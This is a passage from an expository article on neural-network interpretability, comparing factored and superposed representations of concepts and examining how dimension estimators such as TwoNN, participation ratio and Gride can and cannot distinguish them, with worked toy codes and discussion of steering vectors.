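# Tests that tell factored from superposed codes in neural networks: dimension, intervention, independence and new combinations

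## Factored and superposed codes for several concepts

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and between layers it represents the input only as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one input position, such as a word fragment in a text or a patch of an image. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each position has one running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Early layers pass information to later ones only through these vectors.

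A neural network's activation vector nearly always has to represent several things at once. For example, a sentence has a language and a topic, and an object in a picture has a colour and a shape. Each of these properties can take several values and is called a *concept*, or a *factor* when it is one part of the process that generates the data. There are two leading accounts of how concepts share a vector. A network may reserve a separate part of the space for each concept, so that colour and shape never interfere. Or it may spread a very large number of features over overlapping directions, which causes little interference because only a few features are active on any one input.

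The difference matters to anyone who wants to read or edit a network's internals. One can erase colour without affecting anything else if colour has its own directions, but if it shares them with other concepts, erasing it damages those concepts too.

### Directions, subspaces and two formulas

An activation of *m* numbers is a point in a space of *m* dimensions, and the simplest way to record a property is to shift the point in a fixed direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a property a feature and writes the activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In its example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

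A concept with many values may need more than one direction. A *subspace* is a flat set of directions through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Two directions are *orthogonal* when their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. A later layer usually gets a value from an activation by taking the activation's inner product with one direction, so changes along orthogonal directions don't affect the result.

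In a *factored code*, each concept has its own subspace, orthogonal to those of the other concepts, and the activation is the sum of the parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, write this with one vector for each value of each concept. If an input has value c₁ for concept 1, c₂ for concept 2 and so on up to concept *k*, its activation is

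z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ),

and for any two different concepts *i* and *j*,

[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)] · [uⱼ(a′) − uⱼ(b′)] = 0.

The orthogonality condition applies to differences between vectors because one could add a fixed vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any activation. The difference between the red and blue vectors must therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the square and circle vectors, but red and blue may lie at any angle to each other. With six concepts of ten values each, sixty vectors generate a million combinations.

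In a *superposed code*, features share overlapping directions, usually because there are more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give the standard form. With *n* features of strengths f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ in *m* dimensions, where *n* is larger than *m*,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Suppose the directions have length 1 and a later layer measures feature *i* along wᵢ. The result is fᵢ plus *interference*, a contribution of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ from every other active feature *j*. Shi and colleagues cite a classical bound that makes some interference unavoidable. With n features in m dimensions, where n is greater than m, at least one pair of directions must have an inner product with absolute value at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.03,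 and randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about that much. One such overlap is harmless, but with twenty other features active at full strength, the interference typically reaches 0.14, which a threshold can still remove. With a thousand active, it is typically as large as the signal. Features must therefore be *sparse*, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

The survey gives an example with three features represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has inner product −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

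Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress twenty features of differing importance into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, a network kept the five most important on orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, a network with a ReLU at its output kept more than five, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then, at higher sparsity, in other geometric patterns.

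Neither formula refers to individual neurons, which are the single coordinates of an activation. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are each encoded by one neuron and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Neurons that respond to a mix of features are therefore not proof of superposition, which depends on the angles between the feature directions.

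### Composition and superposition in Thorpe's coloured shapes

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that factored and superposed codes are different things, not more and less "spread out" versions of the same thing. His argument uses four codes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 for on-or-off neurons. The neurons must represent sixteen coloured shapes, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes.

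Thorpe's local code has one neuron for each of sixteen objects, such as red circles or red squares, and no neuron for red itself. A *linear probe* (a weighted sum of the activation, fitted to detect some property) would still detect red without error by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Olah concludes that this code still has no red feature, which seems right. Successful probes are therefore weak evidence about which code a network uses.

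The semi-local code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, and a red circle switches on one of each. Olah calls this *composition*, meaning that independent features combine to describe the object. Thorpe's highly distributed code uses just four neurons, which allow sixteen on-off patterns, and gives each object its own pattern. This is *superposition* without composition, and it represents far more objects than there are neurons. However, no part of the pattern stands for the colour, and a linear probe generally cannot recover it.

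Thorpe's labels place these codes on a spectrum from local to distributed, while Olah treats them as two different strategies that compete for the same patterns. Four on-or-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. Four yes-or-no features that can occur in any combination use all sixteen, as do sixteen objects that never occur together, with one pattern each. More generally, *m* neurons can hold about *m* freely combining features, or a number of mutually exclusive items that grows exponentially with *m*, though recovering those items requires a nonlinear readout.

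In an intermediate case, features combine, but only a few at a time. Most combinations then never occur, so their activation patterns can represent other features. Olah interprets Thorpe's semi-distributed code this way. In that code, two neurons firing together represent green and two others represent square. Different colours share neurons with each other, as do different shapes.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contrast in transformers that predict sequences. The network must track several hidden factors from the text it has seen so far, so it stores probabilities for their possible values. A concept with four values takes three numbers, since the four probabilities add up to 1. A *joint representation* stores a probability for every combination of values, so four colours and four shapes need 16 − 1 = 15 dimensions.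 A *factored representation* stores beliefs about colour and beliefs about shape in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, which takes 3 + 3 = 6 dimensions. In general, for N factors of sizes d₁ to d_N, the joint representation needs d₁ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, and the factored one needs (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). The factored representation loses no information as long as beliefs about the concepts are independent. If the text so far shows that an object is either a red circle or a blue square, separate probabilities for colour and shape cannot record which colour goes with which shape. In an experiment with five independent factors, the trained transformer ended up using close to the number of dimensions that the factored representation needs.

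### Two meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" turns up on both sides of this subject with nearly opposite implications. In neuroscience it describes how many neurons are active. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, put local codes at one extreme, with almost every neuron silent, and dense codes at the other, with about half of them active for any given item. Olah follows this usage and equates a dense code with maximal superposition. (The same note also speaks of dense *features*, which are features that are often active. That is a different matter again.)

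Shai and colleagues describe the beliefs about one factor as "dense in their active subspaces", meaning that the activations use the whole of a small subspace in which nearby points represent similar values. A network that stored hue this way might arrange colours in a ring on a plane, with orange between red and yellow. Such a subspace is a part of the code dedicated to one concept, whereas Olah's dense code has no part for colour.

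The two views differ on overlap as well as in vocabulary. In the toy models of superposition, overlap between features is a drawback that arises because the network has too few dimensions, and with enough dimensions the features would become orthogonal. Shai and colleagues reject this for the directions within one factor's subspace. There, the angle between two activations reflects how similar the corresponding predictions are, and extra dimensions would not make the activations orthogonal.

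### Sixteen objects in four dimensions

Two four-dimensional codes for sixteen coloured shapes illustrate the difference. The colours are red, green, blue and yellow, and the shapes are circle, square, triangle and star. *Code F* is factored, with colour in the plane of axes 1 and 2 and shape in the plane of axes 3 and 4. *Code S* is superposed, with colour on axes 1 to 3 and shape on axes 2 to 4, so the two share axes 2 and 3. In both codes, the activation for an object is its colour vector plus its shape vector.

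| Value | Vector in code F | Vector in code S |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| green | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 0) |
| blue | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1, 0) |
| yellow | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 1, 0) |
| circle | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, ½, ½, ½) |
| square | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, ½, −½, −½) |
| triangle | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, −½, ½, −½) |
| star | (0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, −½, −½, ½) |

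A blue triangle is (−1, 1, −1, 1) in code F and (−1, ½, −½, −½) in code S.

Code F puts its sixteen objects on the sixteen corners of a four-dimensional cube, the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Whatever the object's shape, the inner product of its activation with red's vector is 2 if the object is red and 0 or −2 if it isn't, so this product identifies the red objects. Shape works the same way in the other plane.

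F has eight values on four dimensions, so by a plain count of features it is in superposition, which makes it a close relative of Thorpe's semi-distributed code. It is still a factored code, because the definition requires only that colour and shape not overlap with each other, and in F they don't. The only overlaps are between values of the same concept, which never occur together, since nothing here is both red and green.

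*Code C* uses the same sixteen corners but assigns objects to them at random. It is a *combination code*, in which each combination of values has its own point and there is no separate part for colour or shape. Foldiak and Endres draw the same contrast in the brain between codes that assign codewords at random and codes that use different parts of the codeword for different aspects of the item. They note that random assignment does not guarantee sensible generalization, because similar items need not get similar codewords.

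Without the labels, F and C are the same cloud of points, so any statistic that ignores which object is which, such as the distances between points or the spread along each axis, must be equal for the two. They differ only in which object is assigned to which corner. A single linear threshold can separate the four red objects from the other twelve in only 88 of the 1,820 ways to choose their corners, or about 5 per cent. The chance that C is factored by luck is about one in six billion, because only 3,456 of the roughly 21 trillion possible assignments are factored.

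In code S, colour can be read correctly for every object. The inner product with red's vector is 2, 3 or 4 for red objects, depending on the shape, and 0 or less for all others, so a threshold at 1 always separates them. The same holds for the other three colours. Shape changes the inner product, but the shape vectors are half the size of the colour vectors, so the change is never large enough to cause an error.

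Shape cannot be read this way. Consider three objects:

- red circle: (1, 1½, 1½, ½)
- green circle: (1, −½, −½, ½)
- red star: (1, ½, ½, ½)

The red star lies halfway between the two circles. A *linear readout* gives each shape a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and picks the shape with the highest score. If "circle" outscores "star" at both circles, it also outscores "star" at the midpoint, because the difference between the two scores changes at a constant rate along a straight line. So any linear readout that classifies both circles correctly also classifies the red star as a circle.

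A decoder can still recover the shape by reading the colour first and subtracting its vector, which leaves the vector for the shape. A network can carry out these two steps, and the decision between them, with a non-linear layer. Shi and colleagues distinguish *linear superposition*, where a linear decoder recovers the feature to within a stated tolerance, from *non-linear superposition*, where only a non-linear decoder does. They measure recovery by the share of variance explained. If one counts correct answers instead, colour in code S is in linear superposition and shape is in non-linear superposition.

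Code S also shows why shared directions make editing harder. Setting axes 1 and 2 to zero in code F removes colour and leaves shape intact. Removing colour from code S requires setting axes 1 to 3 to zero, which leaves only the last coordinate of the shape. That coordinate separates circles and stars from squares and triangles, but it can't tell circles from stars or squares from triangles. Elhage and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms, saying that under superposition one cannot simply remove a direction, even a known feature direction.

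S is a crude example of a superposed code. Eight directions can't all be nearly orthogonal in four dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between red and circle is ⅔, whereas in a wide network it could be a few hundredths. Its features also aren't very sparse, since two of the eight are active for every object. Larger superposed codes can have much less overlap between directions and much sparser features, which makes them much harder to distinguish from factored codes.

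### Four kinds of test

Researchers can tell factored from superposed codes in a trained network in four ways. They can estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy, both over all inputs and when only one concept varies. They can intervene by rotating or interpolating the activation inside one concept's subspace, then check whether the network behaves as if that concept had taken another valid value and the others had not changed. They can check whether the factors vary independently, which is the condition for a factored code to lose no information. They can also test combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the network has never seen a blue triangle, a code with separate parts for colour and shape can still represent one by combining the parts for "blue" and "triangle", while a combination code has no activation for it.

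All four tests are easiest to interpret if a network uses one code throughout, but a network may combine the two. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually orthogonal planes, and a language model has to handle far more than 500 concepts, most of them irrelevant to any given sentence. The mathematics of sparse features doesn't limit a feature to a single direction, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that sparse coding can also help to find features of higher dimension. A network could therefore use each concept's plane densely, in the sense of Shai and colleagues, even if thousands of those planes overlap.

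## What a dimension estimate measures

Counting dimensions is the easiest of the tests to run, because it needs only recorded activations. The result is easy to misread, because "dimension" has two meanings. The *linear* dimension is the number of linearly independent directions in which the activations vary. The *intrinsic* dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation within a small neighbourhood of the set the activations form, which may be curved. The same activations can have an intrinsic dimension of 20 and a linear dimension of 1,000. Neither number by itself shows whether concepts have their own subspaces.

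### Linear dimension

Linear measures start from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ are the variances along *m* orthogonal directions, the *principal components*. The *effective dimension* is the smallest number *r* of components that together hold 95 per cent of the variance:

λ₁ + … + λᵣ ≥ 0.95 (λ₁ + … + λₘ).

The *participation ratio* avoids the choice of a threshold. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives the formula

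PR = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²).

If *r* eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the participation ratio is *r*. Uneven variances lower it. For example, variances of 10, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1.4, although the effective dimension is 3.

Counting dimensions over all sixteen coloured shapes can't separate codes F, S and C, because the effective dimension is 4 for each. F and C both have variance 1 along each of the four axes, so three components hold only 75 per cent of the variance. S has variances of 1, 1¼, 1¼ and ¼, so three components hold 93 per cent, and a threshold of 90 per cent would have given an effective dimension of 3. The participation ratio is 4 for F and C and about 3.4 for S. The lower ratio isn't evidence of overlap, because a factored code with shape vectors half as long as its colour vectors would have a ratio of 2.9.

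Vary-one data, in which one concept changes while the others stay fixed, are more useful than pooled data. In code F, colour and shape take two dimensions each, and their sum equals the pooled count of 4. In code S, they take three each, and their sum of 6 exceeds the pooled count of 4, which shows that they share axes. In code C, the four colours of a circle span three dimensions about 95 per cent of the time, and the directions differ between shapes.

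The same reasoning covers *N* concepts with *v* values each in a space of *m* dimensions.

| Code | Linear dimensions when one concept varies | Linear dimensions of all inputs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | up to v − 1, the same directions whatever the other concepts' values | the sum of the single-concept counts, up to N(v − 1) |
| Superposed | up to v − 1, along directions that other concepts also use | at most *m*, and less than the sum when concepts share whole directions |
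| Combination | up to v − 1, along different directions for each setting of the other concepts | up to vᴺ − 1, or *m* if that is smaller |

For five concepts of three values each, a factored code can use at most 10 dimensions and a combination code at most 242. A pooled count near 10, such as the 11 that Shai and colleagues found, rules out a joint representation. It doesn't rule out every combination code, because some use fewer dimensions than the maximum, as Code C does by fitting sixteen unrelated points into four dimensions.

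Dimension counts also can't establish that subspaces are orthogonal. If the shape plane of code F tilts 30 degrees towards the colour plane, each concept still takes two dimensions and the pooled effective dimension is still 4, but colour and shape now interfere. Detecting this requires measuring the angles between the subspaces.

### Intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances

Intrinsic dimension depends on how quickly the neighbourhood of a point empties as it shrinks. Halving the radius halves the share of points inside it if they lie on a line, and quarters the share if they fill a plane. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the *pointwise dimension* at *x*, which is

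d(x) = lim (r → 0) log P(r) / log r,

where P(r) is the probability that an activation falls within distance *r* of *x*.

A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle fixes a position on it, but linear dimension 2. A set of *m* separate points has intrinsic dimension 0, because a small enough ball around any point contains no others. Its linear dimension can be as high as *m* − 1. So if a network places the seven days of the week on a ring, those seven points have intrinsic dimension 0 and linear dimension 2.

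No finite sample reaches the limit, so estimators work with the distances between neighbouring points. *TwoNN*, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that points fall independently and that their density is constant out to the second neighbour. The derivation is short:

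1. In *d* dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius *r* is proportional to rᵈ.
2. Given the distance r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂.
3. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre, for any μ ≥ 1, is the ratio of the two volumes, which is μ⁻ᵈ.
4. Lying within r₂/μ means that r₂/r₁ is at least μ. Hence P(r₂/r₁ ≥ μ) = μ⁻ᵈ.

The density has dropped out, and *d* is the only unknown. It follows that log(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the estimate from *n* points is

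d̂ = n / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

Many implementations instead sort the ratios and fit *d* as the slope of a straight line, which gives the same answer in large samples. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on tiny differences between distances.

The *maximum-likelihood estimator* uses *k* neighbours. With Tᵢ(x) for the distance from *x* to its *i*-th neighbour, it is

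d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ(x)/Tᵢ(x)) ]⁻¹, summing over i = 1 to k − 1.

One then combines the values for all points, preferably by their harmonic mean. With k = 2 this is TwoNN. *Gride* keeps to a single ratio per point but takes it from further out, with μ as the distance to neighbour 2k divided by the distance to neighbour *k*. Doimo derives its density,

p(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1)),

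where B is the beta function. A computer then finds the *d* that makes the observed ratios most likely. At k = 1 the formula again reduces to TwoNN, and a larger *k* gives the dimension over a wider neighbourhood.

### What intrinsic dimension leaves out

Intrinsic dimension counts how many quantities vary continuously, not how the network arranges them, so it doesn't depend on the angles between the subspaces that encode different concepts. Suppose each of *N* concepts takes values on a ring. In a factored code, each concept has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 2, and all of them together have intrinsic dimension *N* and linear dimension 2*N*. If the planes of the rings overlap, the intrinsic dimension is still *N*, as long as different small changes in the concepts move the activation differently. If the concepts take discrete values instead, the intrinsic dimension is 0 for factored,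 superposed and combination codes.

A local dimension estimate seems like it could help when features are sparse. If *k* features are active at continuously varying strengths, an activation can move in *k* directions without any feature switching on or off, so the local dimension is *k*. Different sets of active features point in different directions, so the linear dimension, which is the rank across all activations, can be as large as the width. If 20 of 10,000 features are active at a time in a 1,000-dimensional space, the local dimension is 20 and the linear dimension is 1,000.

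In practice an estimator would be unlikely to return 20. TwoNN assumes that a point's neighbours lie on the same 20-dimensional piece, and so have the same active features. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000. Unless a few of those sets are very common, no two activations in a sample of thousands will share one, and the distances between activations will mostly reflect the relative positions of the pieces.

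### The objection from Lipschitz maps

Researchers often plot intrinsic dimension against depth and interpret the curve as showing how a network processes its input. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied all three neighbour-based estimators to 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in spaces of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. In the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), the estimates typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Joshi and colleagues connect the peak with the point where a model settles on an answer.

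Schulte and Rügamer argue that such curves can't be curves of the true intrinsic dimension. Their argument has five steps:

1. A map is *Lipschitz* if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs, pooling, residual additions and the usual normalizations are all Lipschitz. So is attention, provided its inputs are bounded.
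2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. It sends the ball of radius *r* around *x* into the ball of radius L*r* around *x*'s image, so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first. Neighbourhoods of the image therefore empty no faster than neighbourhoods of *x*.
3. The true dimension can therefore only fall or stay level from one layer to the next.
4. Estimates rise in the early layers of many networks.
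5. The estimates therefore don't follow the true dimension, even up to a constant bias.

Rises and falls in the estimates across layers are informative only if the bias is about the same at every layer. The last step therefore challenges the common defence that the estimates are too low but their rises and falls are still informative. If the data form several separate sets with different dimensions, the same argument applies to each set. When Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN on single classes of ImageNet photographs, the estimates for each class still rose through the early layers of the image networks they tested.

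The argument works well for convolutional networks, where each layer's full activation is a function of the previous layer's. It is weaker for language models, because researchers usually record only the final position, and attention brings in information from other positions. The final position's activation is therefore not a function of its own earlier activation alone. If every prompt ends in a full stop, that position starts from the same word vector every time, so its true dimension can only go up. The outputs of successive perceptrons have the same problem, because each is a function of the residual stream, not of the previous perceptron's output. So step 3 does not rule out the peaks that Joshi and colleagues found.

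For text, Schulte and Rügamer give a second argument that doesn't depend on Lipschitz maps. A vocabulary is finite, so the prompts of finite length form a countable set, and a deterministic network maps them to a countable set of activations. Any countable set has intrinsic dimension zero, so the activations do too, at every layer. They limit this argument to text on the grounds that pictures, unlike words, can be blended smoothly. The lemma is correct, and it means that an estimate of 20 for text activations can't be estimating the limit in the definition. But the lemma would also give dimension zero for a network that arranges 365 dates in an obvious ring, so it counts at least as much against taking the limit as against the estimators.

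To explain why independently trained networks give such similar curves, Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances behind the estimates, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. Width can't be the cause, since it was 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between activations hardly changed, and Schulte and Rügamer attributed the growth in distances to the activation vectors getting longer. Longer vectors can't fully explain the higher estimates, because multiplying every activation by the same number leaves all the ratios unchanged, so the cloud of activations must also change shape.

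Schulte and Rügamer found evidence of this in the *entropy* of the variance, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the variance on component *i*. Entropy is high when many directions carry similar variance. In both language models and image networks, it rose and fell across layers much as the intrinsic dimension estimates did. They propose reading those estimates as a sign of how the variance spreads over linear directions. The two quantities aren't the same in general. For example, a long curve that winds through a hundred dimensions has high entropy and an intrinsic dimension of 1. They observed the resemblance in the networks they tested and leave a formal account to future work.

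### Dimension at one scale

Despite these objections, an estimate can still describe how a sample looks at the distances between neighbouring points, without implying anything about smaller distances.

For a strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide, with points about 0.1 apart, TwoNN gives a value near 1, because neighbours differ almost only in their position along the strip. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes 10 units wide and the estimate rises to nearly 2. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension was 2 throughout, but the rise reflects a real change, because differences that were negligible are now large enough for later layers to use. Similarly, the ring of dates has dimension 0 at distances shorter than a day and dimension 1 over a few weeks.

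On this reading, a single estimate is not enough. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating TwoNN on smaller and smaller random subsamples, which increases the distance between neighbours, and looking for a range of subsample sizes over which the estimate stays level. Doimo shows that, for a spiral in a plane with a little noise, the estimate is 2 when neighbours are closer together than the standard deviation of the noise and 1 when they are more than ten standard deviations apart.

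Real data don't always have such a level range. For images of the handwritten digit 1, Doimo's estimates run from 8 to 13 depending on the scale. The estimates are better for a set of 698 computer-generated faces that vary in three known ways (two directions of pose and one of lighting). Both TwoNN and Gride give about 3.5 for these faces at small scales.

Comparing estimates made with the same settings is also safer than relying on absolute values. *Less is More* (2025) runs TwoNN separately on the 128 nearest neighbours of each token's activation, from a sample of 60,000. The estimates vary widely from token to token, which is a reason to doubt any single figure for a whole model. But when the paper fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues, the average estimate fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from that collection and by only about 0.1 on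 Wikipedia or Reddit text. The estimator's bias is hard to accept as the explanation for such a specific change, though the change doesn't show which directions the model stopped using.

### Calibration on data of known dimension

Most calibration studies find that neighbour-based estimators underestimate the dimension. Doimo ran Gride on 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes of various dimensions. The estimates were 1.97 or 1.98 for a true dimension of 2, but for a true dimension of 50 they were 34 using the nearest two neighbours and 30 using neighbours 16 and 32. Schulte and Rügamer used 5,000 points in solid balls, with twenty samples for each dimension, and found that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator fall further below the true dimension as it rises, with the gap growing sharply. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) also reports systematically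 low values for TwoNN and Gride in a comparison where its own estimator, L2N2, recovered the correct dimension.

Dimension estimates come out too low mainly because of edges. In a two-dimensional square, 19 per cent of the area lies within a twentieth of the side length from an edge. In a 50-dimensional cube, more than 99 per cent of the volume lies that close to the boundary. A ball around a point near an edge extends into empty space, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats TwoNN values as lower bounds on the true dimension.

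A calibration in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) had the opposite result. Before measuring the dimension of activations in small networks with 32 hidden units, Adly tested the estimators on similar artificial data, with 500 points on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space and noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a circle, whose true dimension is 1. Adly had decided beforehand to accept a mean relative error of at most 50 per cent, and so drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates for the networks.

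The noise explains most of the disagreement. If the circle has radius 1, its 500 points are spaced 0.013 apart on average. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would put two copies of the same point about 0.4 apart. The noise then almost entirely determines each point's nearest neighbours, and because it fills all 32 dimensions, TwoNN returns a number somewhere below 32. On a sphere of dimension 8, neighbours are roughly 0.6 apart even without noise, so the distortion should be milder. The cubes and balls in the other studies had no noise. Schulte and Rügamer changed the width of the surrounding space while keeping the true dimension at 50, and the estimates barely changed because, without noise, the extra dimensions were empty.

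A TwoNN value is a lower bound only when the noise is small compared with the distance between neighbours. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports that every method tested gives higher values as noise increases, and calls estimation from noisy data "to some extent an ill-defined problem". If noise can move a point in any direction, the possible points fill the whole space, and recovering the smaller dimension requires specifying a scale.

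Linear measures also have errors. Adly tested the participation ratio too and found that it missed the curved structure of the spheres, as expected, because a sphere of dimension *d* spreads over *d* + 1 linear directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio is strongly biased in small samples. Their corrected version recovered the true dimension of synthetic data. For *n* random points spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the uncorrected ratio is roughly *mn*/(*m* + *n*), so 500 activations that fill 1,000 dimensions would appear to fill about 333.

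### The dimension of concept difference vectors

Pooled activations vary in all the ways their inputs do. To isolate one concept, researchers often subtract activations in pairs, which cancels whatever the two inputs share. The average of these differences is a *steering vector*, which they can add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards the concept. Steering works much better for some concepts than for others, and a natural guess is that it works when the differences have low dimension.

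In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this guess on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, 26 about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. For each question, they recorded the activation after the desired answer and after the undesired one, subtracted the second from the first, and ran TwoNN on the differences. They then used held-out questions to measure *steerability*, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer increases as they add more of the steering vector.

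The dimension estimate was a poor predictor of steerability. Across layers and question sets, the correlation between the two was 0.16 to 0.39, depending on the model, and it was positive, when the guess was that it would be negative. With layer controlled for and the models pooled, it fell to 0.07. Its sign also varied, from negative for personas to positive for truthfulness and safety. A much simpler statistic, the squared length of the average difference divided by the variance within the two groups of answers, had correlations with steerability of 0.69 to 0.82.

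The formulas for the codes suggest why. If the two answers differ in a single concept and the code is a sum of parts, every pair has the same difference, u(a) − u(b). The measured differences then form one point with noise around it. TwoNN measures only the noise, so a perfectly clean concept could get a very high estimate. A combination code would give a different vector for each context, perhaps with a lower estimate. Measuring how closely the individual differences agree with their average makes more sense, and Bhattarai and Alhanai found that this kind of alignment predicts steerability nearly as well as their best statistic. But it can't tell a factored code from a superposed one, because changing red to blue adds the same vector to every shape in both code F and code S.

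Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran TwoNN on synthetic superposed codes. Each activation was a target feature plus *k* active background features, from a dictionary with one, ten or a hundred times as many features as dimensions. They varied the width from 512 to 5,120, *k* from 20 to 120, and the limit on the overlap between features from 0.04 to 0.24, with 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. The dimension estimate had a rank correlation of 0.37 with *k*. It tends to rise when more features are active, as the local dimension should, but far too weakly to infer *k* from the estimate. Its rank correlation with overlap, which defines superposition, was only −0.12.

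This is roughly what one would expect with 400 pairs. If the two activations in a pair have different background features, their difference can involve 2*k* + 1 directions (41 to 241 here), and estimators give values far too low at such dimensions even with thousands of points. The pooled correlation between the estimate and how accurately the average difference recovered the target feature was −0.42. But the median correlation among runs with the same width, dictionary, *k* and overlap was 0.006, so the pooled correlation came from differences between kinds of code.

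### Planted codes as a calibration

These results show that it is risky to compare a network's dimension count with a theoretical prediction such as 10 or 242, which assumes noiseless activations and unlimited samples. It is fairer to compare it with the count for artificial activations whose code the researcher has chosen (a *planted* code), using the same sample size, noise and width as the network.

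Code F shows how much noise and width matter. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in every coordinate, its effective dimension is still 4. When the noise rises to 0.05, the effective dimension rises to about 870, because the noise now carries 38 per cent of the variance and is spread over hundreds of components. The participation ratio rises only from 4.2 to 10.5. The coding of colour and shape is unchanged, but someone who looked at the effective dimension alone might conclude that the network no longer used a four-dimensional code.

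To calibrate the tests in this field, a researcher would plant at least three codes, one factored, one superposed and one combination code, each with as many concepts and values as the real data. The planted codes of Bhattarai and Alhanai cover only part of this, since every feature is a single direction and no concept has a subspace of several dimensions. The noise should also resemble the network's, which is rarely equal in all directions because real activations vary with everything else in the input. The researcher can imitate this noise by subtracting the fitted concept parts from the network's activations and adding what remains, in shuffled order, to the planted ones. The researcher then draws as many planted activations as there are real ones, applies the same estimator with the same settings, and repeats the process to see how much the estimate varies.

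Setting a maximum error in advance, as Adly's rule requires, is good practice but the wrong criterion for choosing between codes. An estimator that is off by half can still separate 10 dimensions from 242, while a perfectly accurate count can't separate codes F, S and C, because it gives 4 for each. The choice depends on whether the planted codes produce ranges that don't overlap, and on which range contains the network's value.

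## Dimensions and subspaces in transformers trained on known factors

A dimension count is easiest to interpret when the researcher knows which factors generated the data and can work out how many dimensions each code would need. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes, which met both conditions. The networks used about as many dimensions as a factored code needs. This is good evidence against a joint representation, which stores a probability for every combination of hidden states, but much weaker evidence against superposition.

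### Five processes behind 432 tokens

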